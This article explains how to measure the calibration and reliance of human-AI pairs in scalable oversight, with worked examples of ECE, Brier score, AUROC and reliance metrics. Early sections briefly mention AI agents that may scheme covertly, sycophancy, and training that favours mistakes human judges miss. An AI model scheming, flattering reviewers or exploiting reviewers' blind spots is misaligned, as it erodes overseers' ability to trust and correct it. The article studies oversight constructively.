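# Calibration of the Human-AI Pair as a Safety Measure for Scalable Oversight

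## What are calibration and scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated forecaster gives at 80% confidence are correct. When a person checks an AI system's work with the help of AI, the final verdict carries some degree of confidence. The proposal to measure the calibration of the human-AI pair treats the reliability of that confidence as a matter of safety. The proposal has no founding paper and no standard metric. It draws on weather and medical forecasting, machine learning, the psychology of confidence, and experiments in which people and AI systems decide together.

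### Supervising work one cannot judge

Suppose an AI agent has written a ninety-page report concluding that a new model is safe to release, and a competent engineer who has never worked in that field must accept or reject the report. She can rerun some of the code and look for contradictions, but she has no good way to tell whether the experiments measure what matters, or whether six supporting results are really the same result repeated.

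In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, in which AI agents do safety research and people review it. They focus on honest mistakes rather than sabotage. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the ones human judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In their view, such research should produce a probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), and that probability must be both reassuring and calibrated.

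The engineer can ask a second AI system to look for errors, but that system will miss some too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran frontier models and two commercial review tools over them. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms. An engineer with the best of these tools still has to decide how much to trust each flag and how likely a page with no flags is to be free of errors.

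Scalable oversight usually means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, a definition from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). An older sense, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, is making good use of limited human attention. Some researchers at Google DeepMind call the first problem "amplified oversight" to distinguish it from the second, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a very high target for oversight. For example, when a person judges a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the oversight should be as good as if that person understood all of the program's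 reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. In practice, the two problems often occur together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

Human verdicts of this kind have three main uses. In training, the verdict becomes a label or a reward, so a reviewer who approves work that only looks good teaches the model to produce more of it. Jain and colleagues give misleading information and sycophancy as examples. In evaluation, the verdict contributes to the score or safety assessment used to decide whether to release the model. In monitoring, it determines whether someone intervenes while the system is running. The reviewer's confidence matters in all three, because a developer can send a verdict given with 60% confidence to a second reviewer, but a wrong verdict given with 95% confidence will probably be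 accepted without further review.

Researchers have proposed several techniques to strengthen such verdicts. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. Most of these techniques are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) states that there is no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

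### Measuring calibration

Machine learning mostly uses the definition in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Each answer $\hat{Y}$ comes with a confidence $\hat{P}$, and perfect calibration requires that

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $Y$ is the true answer. Take 100 answers that each carry a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them should be right. If fewer are right the forecaster is overconfident, and if more are right, underconfident.

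No finite set of answers can settle whether the equation holds at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

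Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose the engineer judges 100 separate claims in the report as true or false. On 60 of them she states 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 she states 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. She is overconfident at 90% and slightly underconfident at 60%. The ECE doesn't show this difference because it uses only the size of each gap, not its direction.

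The choice of bins can change the ECE a lot when there are few answers. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example of nine answers with an ECE of 0.104 when sorted into five equal bins. With ten bins, the ECE of the same answers is about 0.18 (if a value on the edge of two bins goes into the lower one). Experiments with human participants seldom have the many thousands of answers that would remove this problem.

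The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. For the engineer, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. Her total is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 19.4, and dividing by 100 gives 0.194. Half of that total comes from the twelve wrong answers she gave at 90% confidence. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

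### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose we replaced the engineer's stated confidence in each of her 100 answers with 74%, since 74 of them were right. The ECE would fall to zero, and the Brier score would be 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, slightly better than her own. But giving every answer the same confidence would not help anyone decide which ones to check again.

The flat figure lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance, while the engineer scores 0.59.

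Stated confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Someone who knew this pattern could sort the answers perfectly, but without knowing it, anyone who took the numbers at face value would believe all of them. The three ways of stating confidence compare as follows on the same 100 answers:

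| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own (90% or 60%) | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 74% on every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.257 | 0.255 | 1.00 |

The Brier score combines the two properties. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) writes it as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the engineer, that is 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194. Her confidence carried information, which improved her score by 0.0054, but stating it on the wrong scale worsened the score by 0.007.

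A wrong scale is the easier fault to repair. Relabelling her 90% as 80% and her 60% as 65% removes her miscalibration and lowers her Brier score to 0.187, which is better than the constant forecast's score. Relabelling can't improve the constant 74% forecast, because it gives every answer the same probability. Choosing the new labels requires answers already marked right or wrong, which are scarce in scalable oversight.

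A low Brier score does not by itself show good calibration, because the score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In one of Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that overstated the risks by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064. In another, where the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts scored 0.167. Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same set of questions.

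### Three ways to form a pair

A human-AI pair is a person and an AI system whose contributions lead to one final judgement. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic workflows, which differ in where the final confidence comes from.

In assistance, a person sees the AI's output and then gives the final answer, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside a vision model's findings. The person weighs the AI's output in their head, so nobody can look up how much weight it received. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use this mental weighing to distinguish assistance from statistical methods.

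In combination, the person and the model judge separately and a formula merges the results. One such formula, from Kerrigan and colleagues, applies Bayes' rule to the model's probability and the person's track record. Suppose a model puts the probability that a claim is true at 0.7, and the engineer, who has not seen that figure, calls the claim false. In the past, she has called 80% of false claims false and 10% of true claims false. The formula multiplies the model's probability for each possibility by the matching rate, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for true and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for false. The combined probability that the claim is true is 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23. The formula assumes that, once the truth of a claim is fixed, her answer does not depend on the model's. If both get the same difficult claims wrong, the combined probability will be too close to 0 or 1 when they agree.

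Routing uses a rule to assign each item to either the human or the AI. Papers also call this delegation, deferral or hybridisation, though Jain and colleagues use "hybridisation" for averaging as well. In their version of routing, an AI fact-checker rated each sentence fifty times. They discarded badly formatted attempts and took the share of the remaining ratings that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. Sentences with a confidence above 0.62 kept the AI's rating, and people rated the others. Any confidence attached to the final answer comes from the party that gave it. Workflows can also be combined. In later experiments, Jain and colleagues gave an AI assistant to the people who rated the uncertain sentences.

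### Better than the person, or better than both

There are two standards of success for a human-AI pair, and they are easy to confuse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it human augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is more commonly called complementarity.

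Augmentation is easy to achieve if the AI is the stronger party. Steyvers and Kumar point out that a person can achieve it by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why the person is there. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the pair achieved augmentation but not complementarity. There can still be good reasons to keep the person. The law may require one, or nobody may yet trust the AI to decide alone, which is the normal situation in oversight.

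Both standards usually refer to accuracy, but a pair can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The measures that Guo and colleagues used, by contrast, score a model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each claim in a set, and 80% of the claims are true. The engineer finds its arguments persuasive and signs off on every claim at 95%. The model's ECE on those claims is zero, but the release decision relies on the engineer's confidence, which is fifteen points too high. Researchers therefore have to decide whose calibration to measure when a person makes the final judgement.

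## What does it mean for a human-AI pair to be calibrated?

A human-AI pair is calibrated when the confidence attached to its final judgement, after the AI has contributed, matches how often those judgements are right. Let $F$ be the final answer, $C$ the confidence attached to it, $Y$ the true answer, and $G$ the group of cases that an item belongs to, such as a type of task or the work of one reviewer. Pair calibration requires that

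$$\mathbb{P}(F = Y \mid C = c,\ G = g) = c$$

for every confidence level $c$ that the pair uses and every group $g$ that matters to whoever relies on the answer. Without the group, this is the definition from Guo and colleagues, applied to the pair's answer instead of the model's. The group comes from Nalisnick and colleagues, who define calibration relative to a chosen way of dividing up the cases.

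### Which answer to score, and when to ask

When a person and an AI work on the same question, there are three answers to evaluate: the person's own, the AI's and the final one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) records each separately. In one of its clinical case studies, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans with help from a simulated AI system. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the final diagnoses 77%.

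Measuring the pair's calibration requires a confidence rating for each final diagnosis. A radiologist who was 60% sure of her first diagnosis and then switched to the AI's has not said how sure she is of the new one. Campagner and colleagues recommend reporting calibration alongside accuracy in tests of complementarity, though they analyse their own case studies by correctness.

Measured calibration can depend on when people are asked how confident they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing explanations for it. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their average confidence rating almost unchanged (3.66, then 3.61). The explanations raised the rating to 3.81 without further improving accuracy. The same people would therefore look more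 overconfident if asked after the explanations than just before them.

A similar problem arises in debates, where a judge's confidence shifts from round to round. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges stated a probability in every round and ended the session when they were ready. Counting only the final probabilities, judges were best calibrated when the debaters were human, with an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.16 when the debaters were GPT-4. Counting the probabilities from every round, the GPT-4 debates had the lowest ECE, probably because judges of those debates often stated 50% to 60%, a range in which judges were better calibrated. The final probability is the relevant one for oversight because someone acts on the verdict it accompanies.

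Some experiments measure calibration even later, after people have stopped using the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 novices on images of blood cells before and after they practised with an AI system. Calibration improved only among those who saw a cautious version of the AI's probabilities. This result shows what people learn from an AI system, and a pair's calibration while the AI is present could be quite different.

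### A worked example

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 two-option questions, 600 at 90% confidence and 400 at 60%. A reviewer sees each answer with the model's confidence, accepts the answer or picks the other option, and then states her own confidence. She accepts all 600 of the 90% answers and 300 of the 60% answers, and overrides the other 100.

| | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Added to ECE | Added to Brier score |
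|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a 90% answer | 600 | 90% | 540 (90%) | 0 | 0 | 0.0540 |
| Model gives a 60% answer | 400 | 60% | 240 (60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.0960 |
| **Model alone** | 1,000 | 78% on average | 780 (78%) | | **0** | **0.150** |
| Reviewer accepts a 90% answer | 600 | 95% | 540 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.0555 |
| Reviewer accepts a 60% answer | 300 | 90% | 195 (65%) | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.0870 |
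| Reviewer overrides a 60% answer | 100 | 80% | 55 (55%) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0310 |
| **Pair** | 1,000 | 92% on average | 790 (79%) | | **0.13** | **0.174** |

For example, the ECE entry for the 300 accepted 60% answers is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the Brier entry is (195 × 0.01 + 105 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.0870.

The reviewer helped a little, raising accuracy from 78% to 79%. With two options, her override is right exactly when the model is wrong, so on the 100 questions where she overrode the model, the pair got 55 right and the model alone got 45. Those ten extra right answers account for the whole rise. Over the full set of questions, however, the ECE worsened from 0 to 0.13 and the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.174.

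Her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's does (both have an AUROC of about 0.71), but her confidence levels are poorly scaled. Anyone who took them at face value would have been worse informed than someone who relied on the model alone. If we relabelled her three levels as 90%, 65% and 55%, the Brier score would fall to 0.147, slightly better than the model's.

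### Acting on an approval

Suppose a manager must decide whether to act on the reviewer's approvals. The reviewer approved 900 answers with an average confidence of 93%, so the manager should expect about 60 of them to be wrong, but 165 are.

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong answer loses four. Acting is then worthwhile only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. A manager who used the model's confidence would act on the 600 answers at 90% and gain 540 − 4 × 60 = 300 units. A manager who used the reviewer's confidence would act on all 900 approvals and gain 735 − 4 × 165 = 75 units, a quarter as much, even though the pair is more accurate than the model.

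All of that loss comes from the 300 approvals of answers the model was unsure about. The reviewer was 90% confident in them, but 65% were right. The other 600 approvals did no harm at these stakes, but her review added nothing because she approved every answer in that group. Her 95% confidence in those answers could still mislead a manager facing higher stakes, for whom the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of error matters.

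The manager should therefore judge an approval by how often similar past approvals turned out to be right, broken down by the reviewer's confidence and preferably by the model's as well. Without this record, the manager should at least see the model's original confidence next to the reviewer's.

### Whose confidence to use

The example used the reviewer's stated confidence, which is the natural choice in assistance, where a person approves the final answer and others rely on that approval. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect it. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants stated their confidence before and after seeing its prediction. Li and colleagues treat the second rating as confidence in the joint decision, but they compared it with the AI's average confidence and calculated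 ECE only for people's confidence in their own answers.

People may also state a confidence they do not hold, so their incentives matter. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, with a small deduction for every extra round. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest reporting. The scores counted towards a leaderboard and did not affect pay.

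When human and model predictions are combined, a formula can supply the confidence instead. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested the Bayesian formula described earlier on image classification. In one case, a person labelled a picture of a bear as a dog, while the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. The combined answer was "bear", with a probability of 0.74. They fitted the method using only ten images with known labels. One classifier's ECE fell from 0.030 alone to 0.013 when combined with human labels, and the ECE also fell for the three other classifiers they tested this way.

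The formula requires independent judgements, so it does not suit a reviewer who has seen the model's answer. A simpler method is to look up how often the pair was right for each combination of model confidence and reviewer verdict, much as Nalisnick and colleagues do in a simulation. On the 1,000 questions, this gives the 90%, 65% and 55% from before. The resulting ECE of 0 is not yet evidence of calibration, because the same answers were used to set and test the probabilities. A fair test needs new questions with known answers. The calculation also helps only if the manager sees the result.

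Many workflows record only whether the reviewer accepted the work, with no confidence level. We can still treat each acceptance as a claim that the work is right and count how often it is. In the example, 735 of the 900 accepted answers were right, or 82%. A manager who treats acceptance as a guarantee is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

The same 1,000 final answers thus get very different scores depending on where the confidence comes from:

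| Confidence used for the final answer | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.174 |
| Past accuracy for each combination of model confidence and verdict | 0 | 0.147 |
| Certainty, whenever the reviewer accepts or overrides | 0.21 | 0.210 |

Researchers should score the pair's output in the form that reaches the person who acts on it. If a hospital shows doctors a computed probability, that means testing the probability. If a company's release process passes on only a signature, it means testing how often signed-off work is sound.

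Acceptance rates can match a model's accuracy, though, even when the reviewer accepts the wrong answers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) groups a model's answers by stated confidence and compares how often the model was right in each group with how often people believed it was right. The weighted average gap is a variant of ECE. For our reviewer, who accepted all of the 90% answers and 75% of the 60% answers, it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. But a reviewer who accepted 90% of the first group and 60% of the second *at random* would have an expected gap of zero in both groups and be right only 70% of the time, well below the model's 78%. The measure therefore can't establish that people accepted the right answers, but it is useful for studying whether they understand a model's confidence signals, which is how *Learning to Trust* uses it.

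It is also unsafe to infer a reviewer's confidence from how decisively they work. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied 541,621 decisions by 483 people reviewing AI bookkeeping, who accepted the model's entries unchanged 71% of the time. They gave higher behavioural scores to reviewers who worked fast, were consistent and rarely revised their own decisions. Among those who rarely revised, one cohort made corrections that no other reviewer overturned 99.2% of the time. Another cohort had a higher behavioural score, but its corrections stood only 5.2% of the time.

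Sinha and Pandey used survival itself to define the cohorts, which partly explains the size of that contrast. Survival is also only a rough proxy for being right. A larger problem for oversight is that survival covers only corrections and leaves out accepted claims, which are the ones a manager would act on.

### Studies that have measured it

Several studies already report the calibration of a final joint judgement, though none uses the term "pair calibration". In 2022, for example, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model and to choose one of five confidence levels for each answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, people and the model were each right 57% of the time alone, and people using the model were right 75% of the time. But the calibration error of people using the model was 12 percentage points, compared with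 6 for either alone. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of a long story (here with a five-minute limit), the error fell from 17 points for people alone to 7 with the model's help, the same as for the model alone.

Assistance made calibration worse on MMLU and better on QuALITY, while accuracy rose on both. Average confidence helps explain this. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80%, which turned slight underconfidence into slight overconfidence. On QuALITY, where people had been clearly underconfident, it rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. The samples are small, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition. The calibration error gives all five confidence levels equal weight, so we can't compare it directly with an ECE.

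*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used the Brier score, on which lower is better. People judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two GPT-4o advisers or a "consultancy" with one adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. The final Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who stated 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy. The paper describes the difference between debate and consultancy as better calibration, but some of it may reflect higher accuracy, because judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

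More often, researchers measure the pair's accuracy but not its calibration. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.158 for people and 0.182 for the AI before any adjustment, but evaluates the combined system by accuracy. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, argue that a model's ECE is a poor guide to how well doctors and the model perform together. They score the joint system by its error rate and by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, but neither shows whether the confidence attached to a joint diagnosis is right.

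### Calibrated on which cases?

A pair can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on one type of claim. If a reviewer approves 200 claims at 80% confidence and 160 of them are true, her expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But suppose 95 of the 100 claims about code were true, and only 65 of the 100 about experimental design. A manager who asks her only about experimental design will get answers that are 15 points overconfident.

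Statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem. If all cases form one group, even a flat forecast like the engineer's 74% counts as calibrated. If each case is its own group, a calibrated forecaster must state the true probability for that case given everything known about it. Nobody can check this directly, because a single case yields only one right or wrong answer. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that a combined prediction can be calibrated for the groups the model distinguishes but miscalibrated for those the person distinguishes.

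Averages can also hide differences between people. In the consultancy condition of the COVID-19 study, overall accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%, but judges who began with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while sceptical judges rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Assigning 60% confidence to every final verdict would therefore be right for the whole sample, but about four points too high for the mainstream judges and four points too low for the sceptical ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 judges and found that their Brier scores varied more after consultancy than after debate. An average over judges is thus a less reliable guide to any one judge in consultancy than in debate.

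Smaller groups give noisier estimates. If a reviewer's true accuracy at 80% confidence is 80%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 4 percentage points with 100 answers and 8 points with 25. Michael and colleagues had 87 GPT-4 debates, too few for a useful estimate of each judge's calibration at each confidence level. Researchers therefore have to choose a few groups that matter for the decision, preferably before seeing the results.

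They must also define those groups by facts available before the true answer is known. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on the questions it got wrong, because its accuracy on them is zero whatever confidence it stated. Calibration therefore can't be checked on those questions alone, even though they are the dangerous ones. In the worked example, the reviewer corrected 55 of the model's 220 errors. This 25% correction rate reflects her reliance on the model, and her calibration score does not show it.

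## How is reliance on AI measured, and what do the measures miss?

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow an AI system's output. One measure of it is the share of a model's errors that a reviewer corrects. Such measures record what people did with the AI's advice, but not how sure they were afterwards.

### Trust is not reliance

Most researchers use Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can record. Appropriate reliance usually means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

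People who report more trust do not necessarily rely more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the correlations between the two and found that they were low on average. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* introduced a new trust questionnaire. Among 146 people whose first judgement in a medical triage task differed from the AI's, scores on this questionnaire correlated at 0.35 with how much they relied on the AI's advice, compared with 0.07 for an older scale of general willingness to trust. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found no correlation between trust in AI and how closely people followed a face-matching system.

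Even when trust predicts reliance, it may not predict appropriate reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues found in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that people with more trust in an AI adviser were more likely to adopt its right answers, but also more likely to give up their own right answers for its wrong ones.

Asking people how much they relied on an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they did. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) compared students' own estimates of their reliance with logs of their ChatGPT conversations. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A short prompt to reflect before answering cut this to 39.7% and made the students' estimates more accurate.

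### Agreement and switching

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the example of 1,000 two-option questions, the reviewer accepted 900 of the model's answers, so her agreement rate is 90%. It would have been the same whether all 100 of her overrides were right, giving the pair a score of 88%, or all were wrong, giving it 68%.

Other measures need to know what the reviewer would have answered alone. Suppose she had written down an answer to each question before seeing the model's, and had been right on 680:

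| Model's answer | Her first answer | Questions | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 555 | Right on all 555 |
| Right | Wrong | 225 | Switched to the right answer on 180, kept the wrong one on 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 125 | Kept the right answer on 55, switched to the wrong one on 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 95 | Wrong on all 95 |

She and the model initially disagreed on 350 questions, and she switched to its answer on 250 of them, a switching rate of 71%. Like agreement, this rate does not depend on whether the switches were wise.

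### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues separate the good switches from the bad ones. Let $H$ be the person's first answer, $A$ the AI's answer, $F$ the final answer and $Y$ the true one. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopt the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own right answer when the AI's is wrong:

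$$\text{RAIR} = P(F = Y \mid H \neq Y,\ A = Y) \qquad \text{RSR} = P(F = Y \mid H = Y,\ A \neq Y)$$

For our reviewer, RAIR is 180 / 225 = 80% and RSR is 55 / 125 = 44%. She usually accepts good advice, but she also often abandons her own right answers when the advice is wrong.

Neither number means much alone. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would, on average, have a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two add up to 100% at any rate of random switching, so only a higher sum, such as our reviewer's 124%, shows that a person can tell good advice from bad.

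*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their RSR was 85.6% and their RAIR was only 10.0%, so the sum was below 100%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched in 14% of the cases where it was wrong and 10% of the cases where it was right. The high RSR therefore reflects a general reluctance to change their minds, not skill at spotting bad advice. This reluctance left them much less accurate than the AI on the 1,953 disagreements, where the AI was right 1,384 times and their final answers were right 626 times.

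Schemmer and colleagues tested 199 people on spotting fake hotel reviews, in a sample where the AI was right half the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR hardly changed (71.9% to 69.5%). The sum of the two rose from 101% to 108%. Switching at random would give 100%, so people without the highlighting did little better than that. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

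The two measures also show when a pair will beat the AI. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair beats the AI when

$$\text{RSR} \times N_{\text{AI wrong}} > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times N_{\text{AI right}},$$

where the two $N$s count only the initial disagreements. For our reviewer, this is 55 > 45, which gives the ten extra right answers found earlier.

RAIR and RSR require reviewers to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which weakens them as measures of oversight in two ways. First, answering beforehand changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who commit to an answer first may be less prone to over-reliance, so the scores may overstate how well reviewers do when they see the AI's answer straight away, as they normally would. Second, answering beforehand is impractical for some tasks. For example, the engineer checking a ninety-page report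 cannot write her own version before she reads it.

RAIR and RSR also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. But the excluded cases include the most dangerous errors for oversight. Our reviewer and the model made the same mistake on 95 questions, and that number doesn't affect either measure.

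### Correction rate and harmful override rate

The correction rate includes those shared errors. It is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the final answer is right. The harmful override rate is the share of the model's right answers on which the final answer is wrong:

$$\text{Correction rate} = P(F = Y \mid A \neq Y) \qquad \text{Harmful override rate} = P(F \neq Y \mid A = Y)$$

Our reviewer corrected 55 of the model's 220 errors, or 25%, and changed 45 of its 780 right answers to wrong ones, or about 6%. We can calculate both rates without recording her answer before she sees the model's. Her correction rate is much lower than her RSR of 44% because its denominator also includes the 95 errors that she would have made herself.

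Together with the model's accuracy $a$, the two rates determine the pair's accuracy:

$$\text{Pair accuracy} = a\,(1 - \text{harmful override rate}) + (1 - a) \times \text{correction rate}$$

Our reviewer raises accuracy from the model's 78% to 79%. If she corrected errors and spoiled right answers at the same rates with a model that is right 95% of the time, she would lower accuracy to about 91%. Whether a correction rate of 25% is good or bad therefore depends on how many right answers the reviewer spoils and how many errors there are to find.

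Scores that average over right and wrong advice can hide a poor correction rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. This result doesn't support adding explanations to help reviewers catch errors, even though the overall score improved.

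### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

All these measures score reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right, which can be unfair. If a reviewer can't check a claim and the model is usually right about such claims, it is sensible for her to follow the model, but doing so counts against her on RSR whenever the model is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Their measure uses four scores:

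- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- $R^m$ is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person did when the two disagreed, but picks the cases ideally.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

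The possible gain from working together is $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, and the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. (This is discrimination between good and bad advice, not the kind that AUROC measures.)

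Suppose that 120 of our reviewer's 350 disagreements, all on questions where the model was 60% confident, concerned claims she could check by running code. On those, her first answer was right 90 times and the model's 30 times. On the other 230, she was right 35 times and the model 195 times. An ideal reviewer would keep her first answer on the first group and follow the model on the second. With the 555 questions that both had right from the start, she would get 555 + 90 + 195 = 840 right. The model alone gets 780, so the possible gain is 60 answers.

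Our reviewer got 790 answers right. She kept her own answer 100 times, when 120 would have been best. If all 100 had been on claims she could check, her expected score would have been 830. Her reliance loss is therefore 10 / 60 = 0.17 and her discrimination loss is 40 / 60 = 0.67. Telling her to trust the model a little less would address the smaller loss. The larger loss arose because she often overrode the model on claims she couldn't check and accepted its answer on claims she could.

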